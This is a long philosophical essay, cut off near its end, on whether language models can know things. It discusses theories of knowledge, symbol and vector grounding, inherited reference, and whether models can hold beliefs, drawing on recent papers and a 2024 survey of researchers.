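# Can Language Models Have Knowledge If Their Text Is Not Grounded in Facts?

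## What a language model does when it states a fact, and what "knowing" means

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about law, medicine, history and train times. Much of what the chatbots answer is true, but some of it is false and reads exactly like the rest. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can know anything, partly because they disagree about what goes on inside it and partly because they disagree about what knowing requires.

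### From a question to a sentence

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training changes the weights a little at a time, so that the network's output comes closer to a target. For a language model the target is text. The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each possible next token is:

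P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". The software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each token of the answer. Attention, the central mechanism in the usual design, passes information between tokens, so the name of a garden early in a question can affect a word late in the reply.

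To continue sentences such as "The Koraku-en garden is in" well, a language model must have a link between that garden and the Japanese city of Okayama somewhere in its weights. No one enters this fact by hand. The model learns it in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from trillions of words of websites, books and other text. None of this text is labelled true or false, and pretraining rewards the model for matching it even where it is mistaken. If the text contained little about a subject, the model still computes a most probable next token, so it can produce a false sentence while working normally. Its probabilities also apply to pieces of text rather than to claims. "Okayama" may score below certainty simply because "the", as in "the city of Okayama", would also begin a true continuation.

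Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample questions with good responses, and after that on human rankings of competing responses, which favour norms such as honesty and helpfulness. For the most capable models, they add tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This stage rewards correctness, whereas pretraining rewards resemblance to what people have written. Many systems can also use tools. The model outputs a search query or command, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the sequence the model uses to make its next prediction.

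The common argument that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They object that it ignores later training, which optimises for things other than prediction, and that it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A student who studies only to pass a chemistry examination may still learn some chemistry. But even if prediction does not rule out knowledge, that is no evidence that the model has any.

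Language models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner collect evidence that their capacity for memorising is limited and that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. This counts against the suspicion that models merely look up stored text and repeat it, like the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which searches a giant database of every possible exchange for the matching reply. A sceptic could accept this and still argue that models do well mainly on cases close to their training data and generalise unreliably beyond it. Some evidence supports that view, since small changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. How far it holds for a given model has to be tested by experiment.

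### Four answers and three questions

Four kinds of answer make the dispute concrete:

- Recalled answer: with no tools, a model correctly says that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama.
- Fabricated answer: in the same confident style, a model cites a court case that does not exist.
- Retrieved answer: a model makes a claim after opening a document that states it.
- Proved answer: a model states a theorem and supplies a proof that a computer has checked.

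Verbs such as "says" and "cites" describe the text a model produces. Part of the dispute is whether that text expresses anything like a belief, as a person's assertion does.

The same procedure produces the recalled and the fabricated answer, and a reader cannot tell them apart by their wording. Anyone can check the retrieved answer against its source document, though the document may be wrong. The proved answer has the firmest support of the four, because a proof checker is a program that verifies each step against fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

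We can ask three questions about each of these: whether the model knows, whether its text expresses knowledge, and whether a reader can come to know something by reading it. People often confuse these questions, but their answers can differ. A printed railway timetable knows nothing, but it expresses what the planners know, and a traveller who reads it learns when the train leaves. A witness may know exactly what happened, yet the jurors learn nothing from her because they have no reason to trust her. So a philosopher who denies that a model knows where Koraku-en is can still accept that the sentence passes on what the writers of guidebooks knew, and that a tourist can learn it from the screen. The fabricated answer fails on all three counts because the case does not exist.

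### What it takes to know that something is so

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. To know that Okayama has a famous garden is one thing. To know Okayama, in the sense of being familiar with the city, is another, and so is knowing how to prune a pine. The usual starting point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets it out in its revision of January 2026, is an account with three conditions. A subject, meaning whoever does the knowing, knows a claim exactly when all three of these hold:

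1. the claim is true;
2. the subject believes it;
3. the subject's belief has justification.

This "justified true belief" account was put into words mainly by its twentieth-century critics. Textbooks often present it as the traditional view, which the encyclopedia calls a convenient fiction. The account is still useful because each condition clearly rules out some cases that aren't knowledge.

The truth condition excludes spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose before it came back and won. Most philosophers treat that use of the word as exaggeration. A claim can be true even if nobody can establish it. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it still landed heads. Belief here means outright belief, in which a person has settled the question rather than merely thinking something likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is sure for no reason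 that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if the guess is right. But a person can have a justified belief without ever having defended it. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, although they have never tried to justify that belief and would have no idea how to begin.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket, so his belief is true. It is also justified, given Gettier's assumptions that a person can be justified in believing something false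 and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Smith does not know this, however, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, and he based it on the coins in Jones's. Nearly all epistemologists accept that such cases refute the claim that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge, but they have not agreed on a replacement account. Likewise, a language model's true and well-supported answer may not be knowledge if its support is connected to its truth only by accident.

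Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief, and the answer matters a good deal for machines. Internalists hold that only things within the subject can justify a belief, either what the subject can find by reflection or, more broadly, the subject's mental states. Externalists let other facts count, such as whether the belief came from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* illustrates the appeal of internalism with a man who believes that a telecom company's shares will fall tomorrow. If someone asks him why, he cannot just repeat himself, and "Karen told me" helps only if he has some reason to think that Karen is a good guide to share prices, so a rational believer seems to need reasons of his own.

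Externalists answer that such chains of reasons have to stop somewhere. It is hard to say what reason a person has for believing that there is a cube on the table in front of her, but externalists think the belief can be justified simply because it arose in the right way. David Armstrong, an early externalist, added that what makes a belief justified may differ from the signs we use to tell whether it is, just as a correct definition of albinos might be useless for finding one. Internalists reasonably reply that a curious person who is told her beliefs are justified if they meet some external condition will want to know whether they meet it, which sends her back to looking for reasons.

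To judge whether the model knows the recalled answer, an externalist will want to know how often this model answers such questions correctly, while an internalist will want to know what reason it has for putting the garden in Okayama. That reason is harder to find when the answer came straight from the weights.

### The argument against model knowledge

Sceptics about model knowledge rely on different considerations, but most of them fit into one argument with five premises about what a knower needs:

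1. A knower has internal states that are about things in the world.
2. A knower believes what it knows.
3. The belief is true, and its truth is not a matter of luck.
4. A knower has reasons for the belief.
5. A knower aims at the truth.

If knowledge requires everything on this list and a language model lacks at least one item, then the model does not know. This argument is valid, and the sceptic needs only one item to make it. But knowledge must really require that item, and models must really lack it. A requirement strict enough to exclude models may also exclude people. For example, if knowing something required being able to state reasons for it, a person who couldn't explain why five and five make ten would not know that they do.

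In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) measure language models against justified true belief. They conclude that models have neither belief nor justification and do not evaluate truth, so crediting them with human-like knowledge is a category mistake. They propose a separate word, "knowledgeS", for the structured text that models produce. Much of their argument depends on the claim that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so machines cannot believe unless we redefine the term. This assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether models have mental states. They also set aside rival theories of knowledge, though they grant that reliabilism, an externalist view that replaces justification with a dependable process, could allow for knowledge in animals and machines. Their conclusion therefore holds only for justified true belief, which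 few philosophers now accept as a complete account of knowledge.

Philosophers dispute most of the five premises even when the knower is human. They disagree least about whether knowledge requires states about the world. Knowing that a garden is in Okayama involves some state about Okayama, but philosophers disagree about what makes a state about one thing and not another.

The claim that knowledge requires belief is more open to challenge. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, but correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that the man had learned these facts and still remembered them, so he knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers reply that he does believe it tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel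 found in 2013 that many ordinary speakers share Radford's judgment. Maria Antognazza goes much further, arguing that a person can't both know and believe the same thing, but few epistemologists agree with her. If Radford is right, showing that a language model has no beliefs is not enough to show that it has no knowledge.

Philosophers widely accept that knowledge rules out luck, and since Gettier much of their debate has been about how to state that condition. But some also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. It seems right to count every student who answers "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Researchers who test language models have often used "know" in a similar way. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that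 an influential 2019 paper counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". In that sense, a model that recalls the right answer has knowledge, which largely settles the question. Most philosophers who accept the weaker sense think there is also a stronger one, and the argument that models lack knowledge is about the stronger sense.

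Internalists and externalists disagree over the premise about reasons. An externalist can accept that a knower needs justification but deny that the knower must be able to produce it.

The requirement that a knower aim at truth appears mainly in virtue theories, which explain knowledge by the knower's good intellectual qualities. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which involve a motive to reach the truth. Ernest Sosa requires skill, which he explained in a 2007 work as a mechanism that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. A mechanism can have that tendency without a motive, so a sceptic who relies on this requirement needs something closer to Zagzebski's version than to Sosa's.

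### What researchers thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4% described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. The answers to two of the questions are below. The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know, now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
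| Can language models know, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The philosophers clearly answered no to the first question. The computer scientists' split doesn't favor either side, because there were only about 38 of them and three percentage points is roughly one person. In both groups more people said yes to the theoretical question, which suggests that many thought the obstacle was the models of the day, not machines in general. But the largest share of philosophers, about 43%, took neither side on that question. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can have knowledge. The researchers had deliberately left that question ambiguous, so some people may have had animals in mind.

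Fierro and colleagues suggest that computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether models know things because they define knowledge differently. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed with a definition of knowledge as true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed with it. The groups were closer on justified true belief, which 57% of the computer scientists and 47% of the philosophers agreed with. The definition based on intellectual virtue had the most support among philosophers, at 62%, and 57% of the computer scientists also agreed with it. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, but group totals cannot show that the people who favoured the true-belief definition were the ones who said that models know.

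The paper is less reliable on who held which theory. It attributes justified true belief to Robert Nozick and says Gettier refuted him, but Gettier named Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer in his 1963 paper, and Nozick's theory came out in 1981. Alston (1998), in *The distinction applied to knowledge*, explains that for Nozick a true belief is knowledge when it "tracks" the truth, an externalist view that doesn't require justification. The error has little effect on the percentages because respondents rated definitions in plain words.

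The researchers recruited the 105 volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the figures only loosely represent the volunteers' professions. They also reflect opinions about the models of 2024. Llama-3-8B, the model used for the platypus quiz in the same paper, was small and had no access to search or a proof checker. A later survey of researchers, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), found that most respondents did not accept the word "intelligent" for systems built on language models. That survey did not cover knowledge, which can be a separate question from intelligence. Albert's quiz answers, for example, raise the question of what he knows but not of how clever he is.

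## What it means for words to be grounded

The sceptic's first premise is that a knower has internal states about things in the world. People who doubt that language models have such states often say that the models' text is "not grounded in facts", which can mean three things. It can mean that the words refer to nothing, so that "Okayama" in a model's answer is a string of letters with no connection to the city. It can also mean that no evidence supports the model's claim, or that the claim is false.

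### Reference, support and truth

Referential grounding is the connection that makes a word or internal state be about a particular thing in the world. Epistemic grounding is the connection between a claim and whatever makes it likely to be true or gives good reason to accept it. A sentence normally has to be about something before it can be true or false, so anyone who complains that a chatbot's answer is false has already treated its words as referring, at least as readers understand them. Support is a separate matter, because a true sentence can lack it and a false one can have it:

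| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A model opens a current guidebook and reports that Koraku-en is in Okayama. | A model opens an official timetable with a misprint in it and reports the time printed there. |
| **Unsupported** | A model with no information about Koraku-en picks Okayama at random from a list of Japanese cities. | A model cites a court case that does not exist. |

The recalled answer is true, but philosophers disagree about whether an answer that comes straight from the model's weights has support, so its place in the table is unsettled.

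Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, build this distinction into their definition of "hallucination", the usual word for a model's made-up output. They count a statement as a hallucination if the evidence available for the task does not support it, even if the statement is true. In one of their examples, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about writing Python code, but nothing in Klarna's customer-service material supports the answer. A programming manual would support it, so whether a claim has support depends on which evidence we consider. By the same definition, a model that faithfully repeats an error in its sources produces a falsehood without hallucinating.

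The fabricated answer fails in all three ways. The name of the invented case refers to nothing, no record supports the citation, and the claim that a court decided the case is false. But the word "court" in the same sentence may refer to courts as well as it does anywhere else.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Many AI programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and Harnad asked how those symbols could mean anything to the system itself, and not just to the people reading its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up any word leads only to more Chinese characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by using what they know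 about the world and about languages. But someone with no first language would never learn what any of the characters meant.

Harnad's solution was that some words have to get their meaning from an ability to recognise things through the senses, and other words can then build on those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can identify the first zebra she sees if she has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. So Harnad accepted that people can learn much of their vocabulary from other words, as long as they learn some of it through the senses.

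In 2020 the linguists Emily M. Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models. In their story, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when the islander says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus has learned only form, meaning the observable marks or sounds of language. They take meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker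 intends to communicate.

The octopus story supports two separate claims. The first is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when a question requires more than it has learned from text. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this is weak evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction, because a chatbot's training text contains far more about bears than the octopus overheard. The second claim is that even perfect replies from the octopus would not be about bears. Good answers alone cannot refute this, so the dispute is about what connects words to things.

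### Five senses of grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) restates Harnad's question for language models, which compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of applying rules to symbols. It asks whether a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world independently of the meaning that human readers project onto them. If ants happen to trace the word "Paris" in the sand, a passer-by can read it, but the ants have not referred to Paris.

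Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "Koraku-en" to the garden.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a representation to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
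- **Relational grounding** connects a representation to other linguistic representations, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** connects the ways in which different speakers use a word, as when two visitors work out which garden they are both talking about.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects a representation to a store of information, such as a database of Japanese gardens.

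The "epistemic grounding" that words get from being connected to a database is weaker than the support that knowledge needs. The database can be full of mistakes, and the connection does not make any particular claim likely to be true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A mental picture of a football pitch is another representation, so something must still make it about a pitch. Connections between words lead only to more words, as in the Chinese dictionary. Two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their thoughts already have meaning. Database entries need meaning as much as the words that point to them. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that only the referential sense of grounding matters to it.

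Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. This exception matters for the proved answer because a formal proof depends heavily on such words. Mathematicians also have no causal contact with numbers, so it would be strange to require it of a model.

### How feedback could connect a text-only model to the world

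Their account of reference comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by what the state is for. The first of its two conditions is that the state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. This is not enough, because every effect carries information about its cause. A representation must also be able to be wrong, and smoke cannot misrepresent fire.

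The other condition is a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped the owners of past hearts survive, and a heart that stops pumping fails at that function. In the same way, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. If an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

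Applied to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. Guidebook writers generally put Koraku-en in Okayama because it is there.
2. Pretraining fits the model's weights to this text, which gives its internal states an indirect causal link to the garden.
3. In feedback training, people compare the model's answers. If they prefer accurate answers, training makes accurate answers more probable.
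4. Internal states that help to produce true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry, so carrying that information becomes their function.
5. Whether they perform this function well depends on how the world is, and not just on which words tend to follow which. The states are therefore about the world, and so are the sentences they help to produce.

People also rely on indirect links all the time. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models depend entirely on such links, which is a substantial difference from animals.

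The argument allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. A model that sometimes invents court cases can still have states whose function is to carry information about courts, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. So the fabricated answer does not show that a model's words never refer to anything.

In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that pretraining is what makes models so impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning, a later and relatively marginal stage of training, made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters. Many simple animals have states that represent their surroundings but do nothing remarkable with them. Fine-tuning has also become more central to what models can do, so it is now harder to call it marginal.

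A more serious difficulty is that people can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they share a mistake, training favours the mistaken answer, and the function it creates may be to match their opinions. Automatic tests avoid this problem, but they mostly cover code and mathematics, not gardens. Probably few people have compared answers about Koraku-en, so the states behind the recalled answer would have to get their function from feedback on other topics. That could happen, since the same weights contribute to answers on many topics, but the argument does not show that it does.

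Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states came to match the position on the board. When researchers changed those states so that one player's disc counted as the other's, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so a sceptic can say the model is still only tracking a pattern in its input. Sentences about Okayama don't determine where anything is, because they can be wrong.

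The account also has the strange consequence that two identical models could differ in whether their words refer. Developers start training with random weights, which could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, exactly match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give identical answers, but only the trained model would have the history that reference requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. If they are right, no test of a model's answers alone could settle whether its words refer.

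### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model does not need a camera or a robot body for its words to be grounded, because feedback can connect it to the world through text alone. They also argue that adding either one would not be enough, because a new kind of input does not guarantee the right history of selection.

CLIP, for example, is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It succeeds whenever it finds the right pair, so its training does not clearly favor states that track dogs over states that track only patterns in pictures of dogs. The contrast with feedback training is not entirely sharp, since captions and preferences are both human judgments. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. Its developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements gave the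 model's words no new connection to the world.

On this account, however, training that combines perception, action and success can provide referential grounding of its own. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from combinations of images, language and movement, and some of their internal states persist because they help the system act successfully.

None of this is meant to show that language models know anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The neurons that detect edges represent edges without knowing anything about them. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. A defender of the theory could accept that a controller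 has a state about temperature, because having such a state is far from knowing anything.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes error possible. Unlike a mere string of letters, a state about Koraku-en can be wrong about it.

### Is there a problem to solve?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) deny that there is a symbol grounding problem. They reply that Bender and Koller expect too much of a speaker in their octopus story. The octopus could not pick out the right object from several, but people often can't either. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who is completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was can still use the name to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China but can still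 write about them. This is a good reply because it shows that being unable to recognise a bear does not make the word "bear" meaningless.

Cappelen and Dever's main argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT can tell people that Paris is the capital of France. They conclude that it can talk about the world, and so must meet whatever condition this requires. The sceptic reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that ChatGPT cannot talk about the world because it fails to meet some condition for doing so, such as contact with things outside language. We do not need a theory of reference to know that people can talk about Paris, and we are much more confident of that than of any theory. Cappelen and Dever think the same is true of ChatGPT.

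Users, however, observe only a sentence that they understand as being about Paris, and they would understand the same words if ants had traced them in the sand. Unlike ants, chatbots answer follow-up questions, and the billions of conversations that people have had with them need some explanation. One possible explanation is that models have learned to arrange words that already mean something to their readers. Cappelen and Dever's reply therefore depends on their general method of taking such observations at face value. They have a stronger case when they say that a sceptic should not treat a disputed theory of reference as certain.

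### Borrowed and inherited reference

Floridi and colleagues accept that there is a problem but argue that language models get round it without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person reads text and interprets it, and can also experience the world directly. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and a person interprets the output. For a person in situation h, they call the model's route sound when

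P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A model's words are grounded when every claim a reader takes from them is one that a well-informed person could have taken from reliable text. In one example, a model lists light, carbon dioxide and soil, but the reliable text does not support soil. That one unsupported claim makes the answer ungrounded.

The model never experiences the world directly. Floridi and colleagues argue that the training text has meaning only because the people who wrote it have seen snow, grasped objects and taken responsibility for what they claimed. The model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is true. In reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that even if some of a model's internal states track things in the world, those states do so only by relying on connections that people have already made.

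Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this dependence because they ask whether a model's states refer, not where the reference came from. Floridi and colleagues themselves count reading reliable documents as one way an author can be connected to Paris. Their diagram cannot settle the question either, because they chose to give direct experience only to humans and to make interpretation a human act.

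The strongest part of the case that text-only models lack grounding goes back to Harnad. Someone who reads about uranium has already handled metal and felt heat, and can use those experiences to understand the new word. A text-only model has no such experiences. The disagreement is about whether each speaker needs some direct contact with the world or can rely on the contact that others in the community have had.

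Floridi and colleagues also argue that hallucinations are inevitable because an ungrounded model has no independent way to check whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Berlin. But referring to something and being able to check claims about it are different abilities. A child who has heard of the Eiffel Tower can talk about it and still think it is in Berlin.

The idea that a community can supply the contact comes from Kripke's account of names. Someone gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to the same thing because a chain of use connects them to it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024, arguing that the words in a model's input have a history of referring to things and so are not bare strings. Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data.

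Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this approach but thinks it is incomplete. A chain of use explains how "Paris" is connected to a city, but not how a model distinguishes the French capital from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that words have "referential profiles", patterns of distinctions, inferences and corrections that help speakers keep track of what they are talking about. People develop these profiles partly through perception and memory. A model has only the traces that human profiles leave in text, which training turns into numerical patterns that different contexts can activate.

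Rhee also explains how a language model differs from a book. We don't ask whether a book understands its sentences, because we assume that a human author meant something by them. No author wrote the new sentences a model generates, so if they refer independently of their readers, the explanation must lie in the process that produced them. Rhee concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding, and treats findings about models' internal workings as indirect evidence for this.

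Inherited reference plausibly explains the difference between the recalled and the fabricated answers. People have long used "Okayama" as the name of a city, so a model's use of the name can inherit its reference. No one has used the name of the invented court case for a real case, so the model has no reference to inherit. A sceptic can object that Kripke requires a person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when calling the pet. If language models cannot have intentions, a defender of inherited reference has to explain why models can refer without them.

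### What the premise can establish

A text-only model lacks the direct perceptual contact that Harnad thought some words must have. To conclude from this that its words do not refer, we must assume that every speaker needs such contact. The examples of distant mountains and uranium don't settle whether a speaker could refer to things without any. The accounts on which a model's words do refer also depend on disputed theories. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the best theory of meaning for neural networks may be quite different from the theories developed for animals. They also suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that do not match human concepts. The first premise of the argument against model knowledge is reasonable, but it is not clear that language models fail to meet its requirement.

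If they do fail, then the model does not know where Koraku-en is, though its text may still pass on what guidebook writers knew.

If models do meet the requirement, we still know very little about whether a particular answer is knowledge. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and "Koraku-en is in Kyoto" are both about the same garden. Because the Kyoto sentence refers to the garden, it is false rather than meaningless, but reference gives no reason to accept the Okayama sentence. Even someone who has only just heard the name Koraku-en refers to the garden when guessing that it is in Kyoto. If a model opens a guidebook before answering, its words may refer to the same things as before, but a document now supports its claim.

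## Whether a model can hold beliefs and be a knower

The sceptic's second premise is that a knower believes what it knows. A guidebook can support the claim that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama even if nobody believes it. But to know where the garden is, a model would have to believe that it is in Okayama, not merely produce a sentence that says so. Some critics argue that a language model is not the kind of thing that can have beliefs. Others allow that it might be, but doubt that its answers are coherent enough to count as beliefs.

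### The map and the abacus

Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don’t know anything* that a language model, like a map or an abacus, has no knowledge. People use maps to reach their destinations and abacuses to work out their debts, but these tools have no goals of their own, and the knowledge belongs to the people who design and use them. In their view, a language model likewise performs our tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards. They argue that, strictly speaking, a model does not do anything at all, so it is in no position to know anything.

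Being a tool does not by itself prevent something from knowing. People breed and train guide dogs to do a job, and a guide dog may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog is a living animal with needs and aims of its own. That answer depends on the claim that a knower must have needs and aims, which has to be shown. Their two-page letter asserts this claim more than it argues for it.

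Sceptics also say that a model of something cannot become the thing it models. This is true of storms, since a simulated storm produces no rain, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. The two sides disagree about whether believing is more like raining or more like playing chess, and calling the system a "model" does not settle the question. An abacus does nothing until someone moves the beads, whereas a language model connected to a search engine can run a search, read the results and search again. This makes it more like an agent than an abacus is, although a sceptic can point out that a thermostat also responds to results.

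Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction from observations can supply an understanding of causes. If lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and then red, anyone who watches for a while can predict that green comes after red without knowing what produces the lights (a traffic signal outside the window) or what would make them stop. The researchers cite evidence from developmental psychology that people get their concept of a cause from experience of their own and other people's purposeful actions.

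Goddu and colleagues are right that a pattern usually fits several possible causes. But text also includes people's explanations of what causes what, and reports of what happened when someone changed something. A reader who has never touched a traffic signal can learn from a book that a timer controls it. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the reader already understands what it is to make something happen, and that a model has no such starting point. This reply applies Harnad's problem about first words to causes. Later training further weakens the comparison between a model and someone watching patterns of lights. When a model writes code and training favours the attempts that pass the tests, the model's output affects what happens next. This is closer to learning from action than to learning from watching, though it does not prove that the model has a concept of cause.

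Even if models have no causal understanding, a recalled answer may still count as knowledge. Many people know that aspirin relieves headaches without knowing how it works, and knowing which city a garden is in seems to require even less understanding of causes. The argument about causes may show that a model cannot know some things, but to show that it knows nothing, Goddu and colleagues need the stronger claim that every belief about the world depends on a grasp of causes.

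### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism explains belief in terms of what believers do instead of what they are made of. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Suppose a model says that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama, plans a day trip there with the right train, and corrects a user who thinks it is in Kyoto. We can predict all three responses by attributing to the model a desire to help and a single belief, that the garden is in Okayama. Interpretationists hold that the model has this belief if enough of its behaviour can be predicted in this way.

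Interpretationism may be too generous in attributing beliefs. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. An interpretationist can reply that this supposition adds nothing to a simple description of the switch, whereas nobody can predict a chatbot's travel advice by following billions of weights. A harder case is Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a giant database. Its replies would be as predictable as those of a person with beliefs, so an interpretationist must either say that it has beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

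Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their argument, simplified and applied to geography, goes as follows:

1. ChatGPT reliably and correctly answers a variety of questions about geography.
2. Anything that does this knows things about geography.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs about geography.

They treat answering questions as strong evidence of knowledge or belief, not as what knowledge or belief consists in. Similarly, finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to let him go. Block's machine likewise shows that good answers could mislead us about whether a system has a mind, which we already knew.

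The second step has some force, because teachers rely on it whenever they set an exam. Cappelen and Dever add that if Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, names the capital of Spain without knowing it, its success looks like an unexplained fluke. But training on text in which people call Madrid the capital of Spain explains the answer, whether or not we call the result knowledge. Cappelen and Dever reply to such explanations that a system can do a high-level thing by doing a low-level thing. They imagine a mathematician who proves theorems by making chalk marks and watching for approval in the audience's faces. A horse called Clever Hans once seemed to do sums but was reading its trainer's posture, and nobody now thinks it could add. But if the imaginary mathematician can produce new lemmas and use them in new proofs, they say, at some point he is simply doing mathematics. Their test is how flexible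 and wide-ranging the ability is. This is sensible, though it leaves many cases between the horse and the mathematician unsettled.

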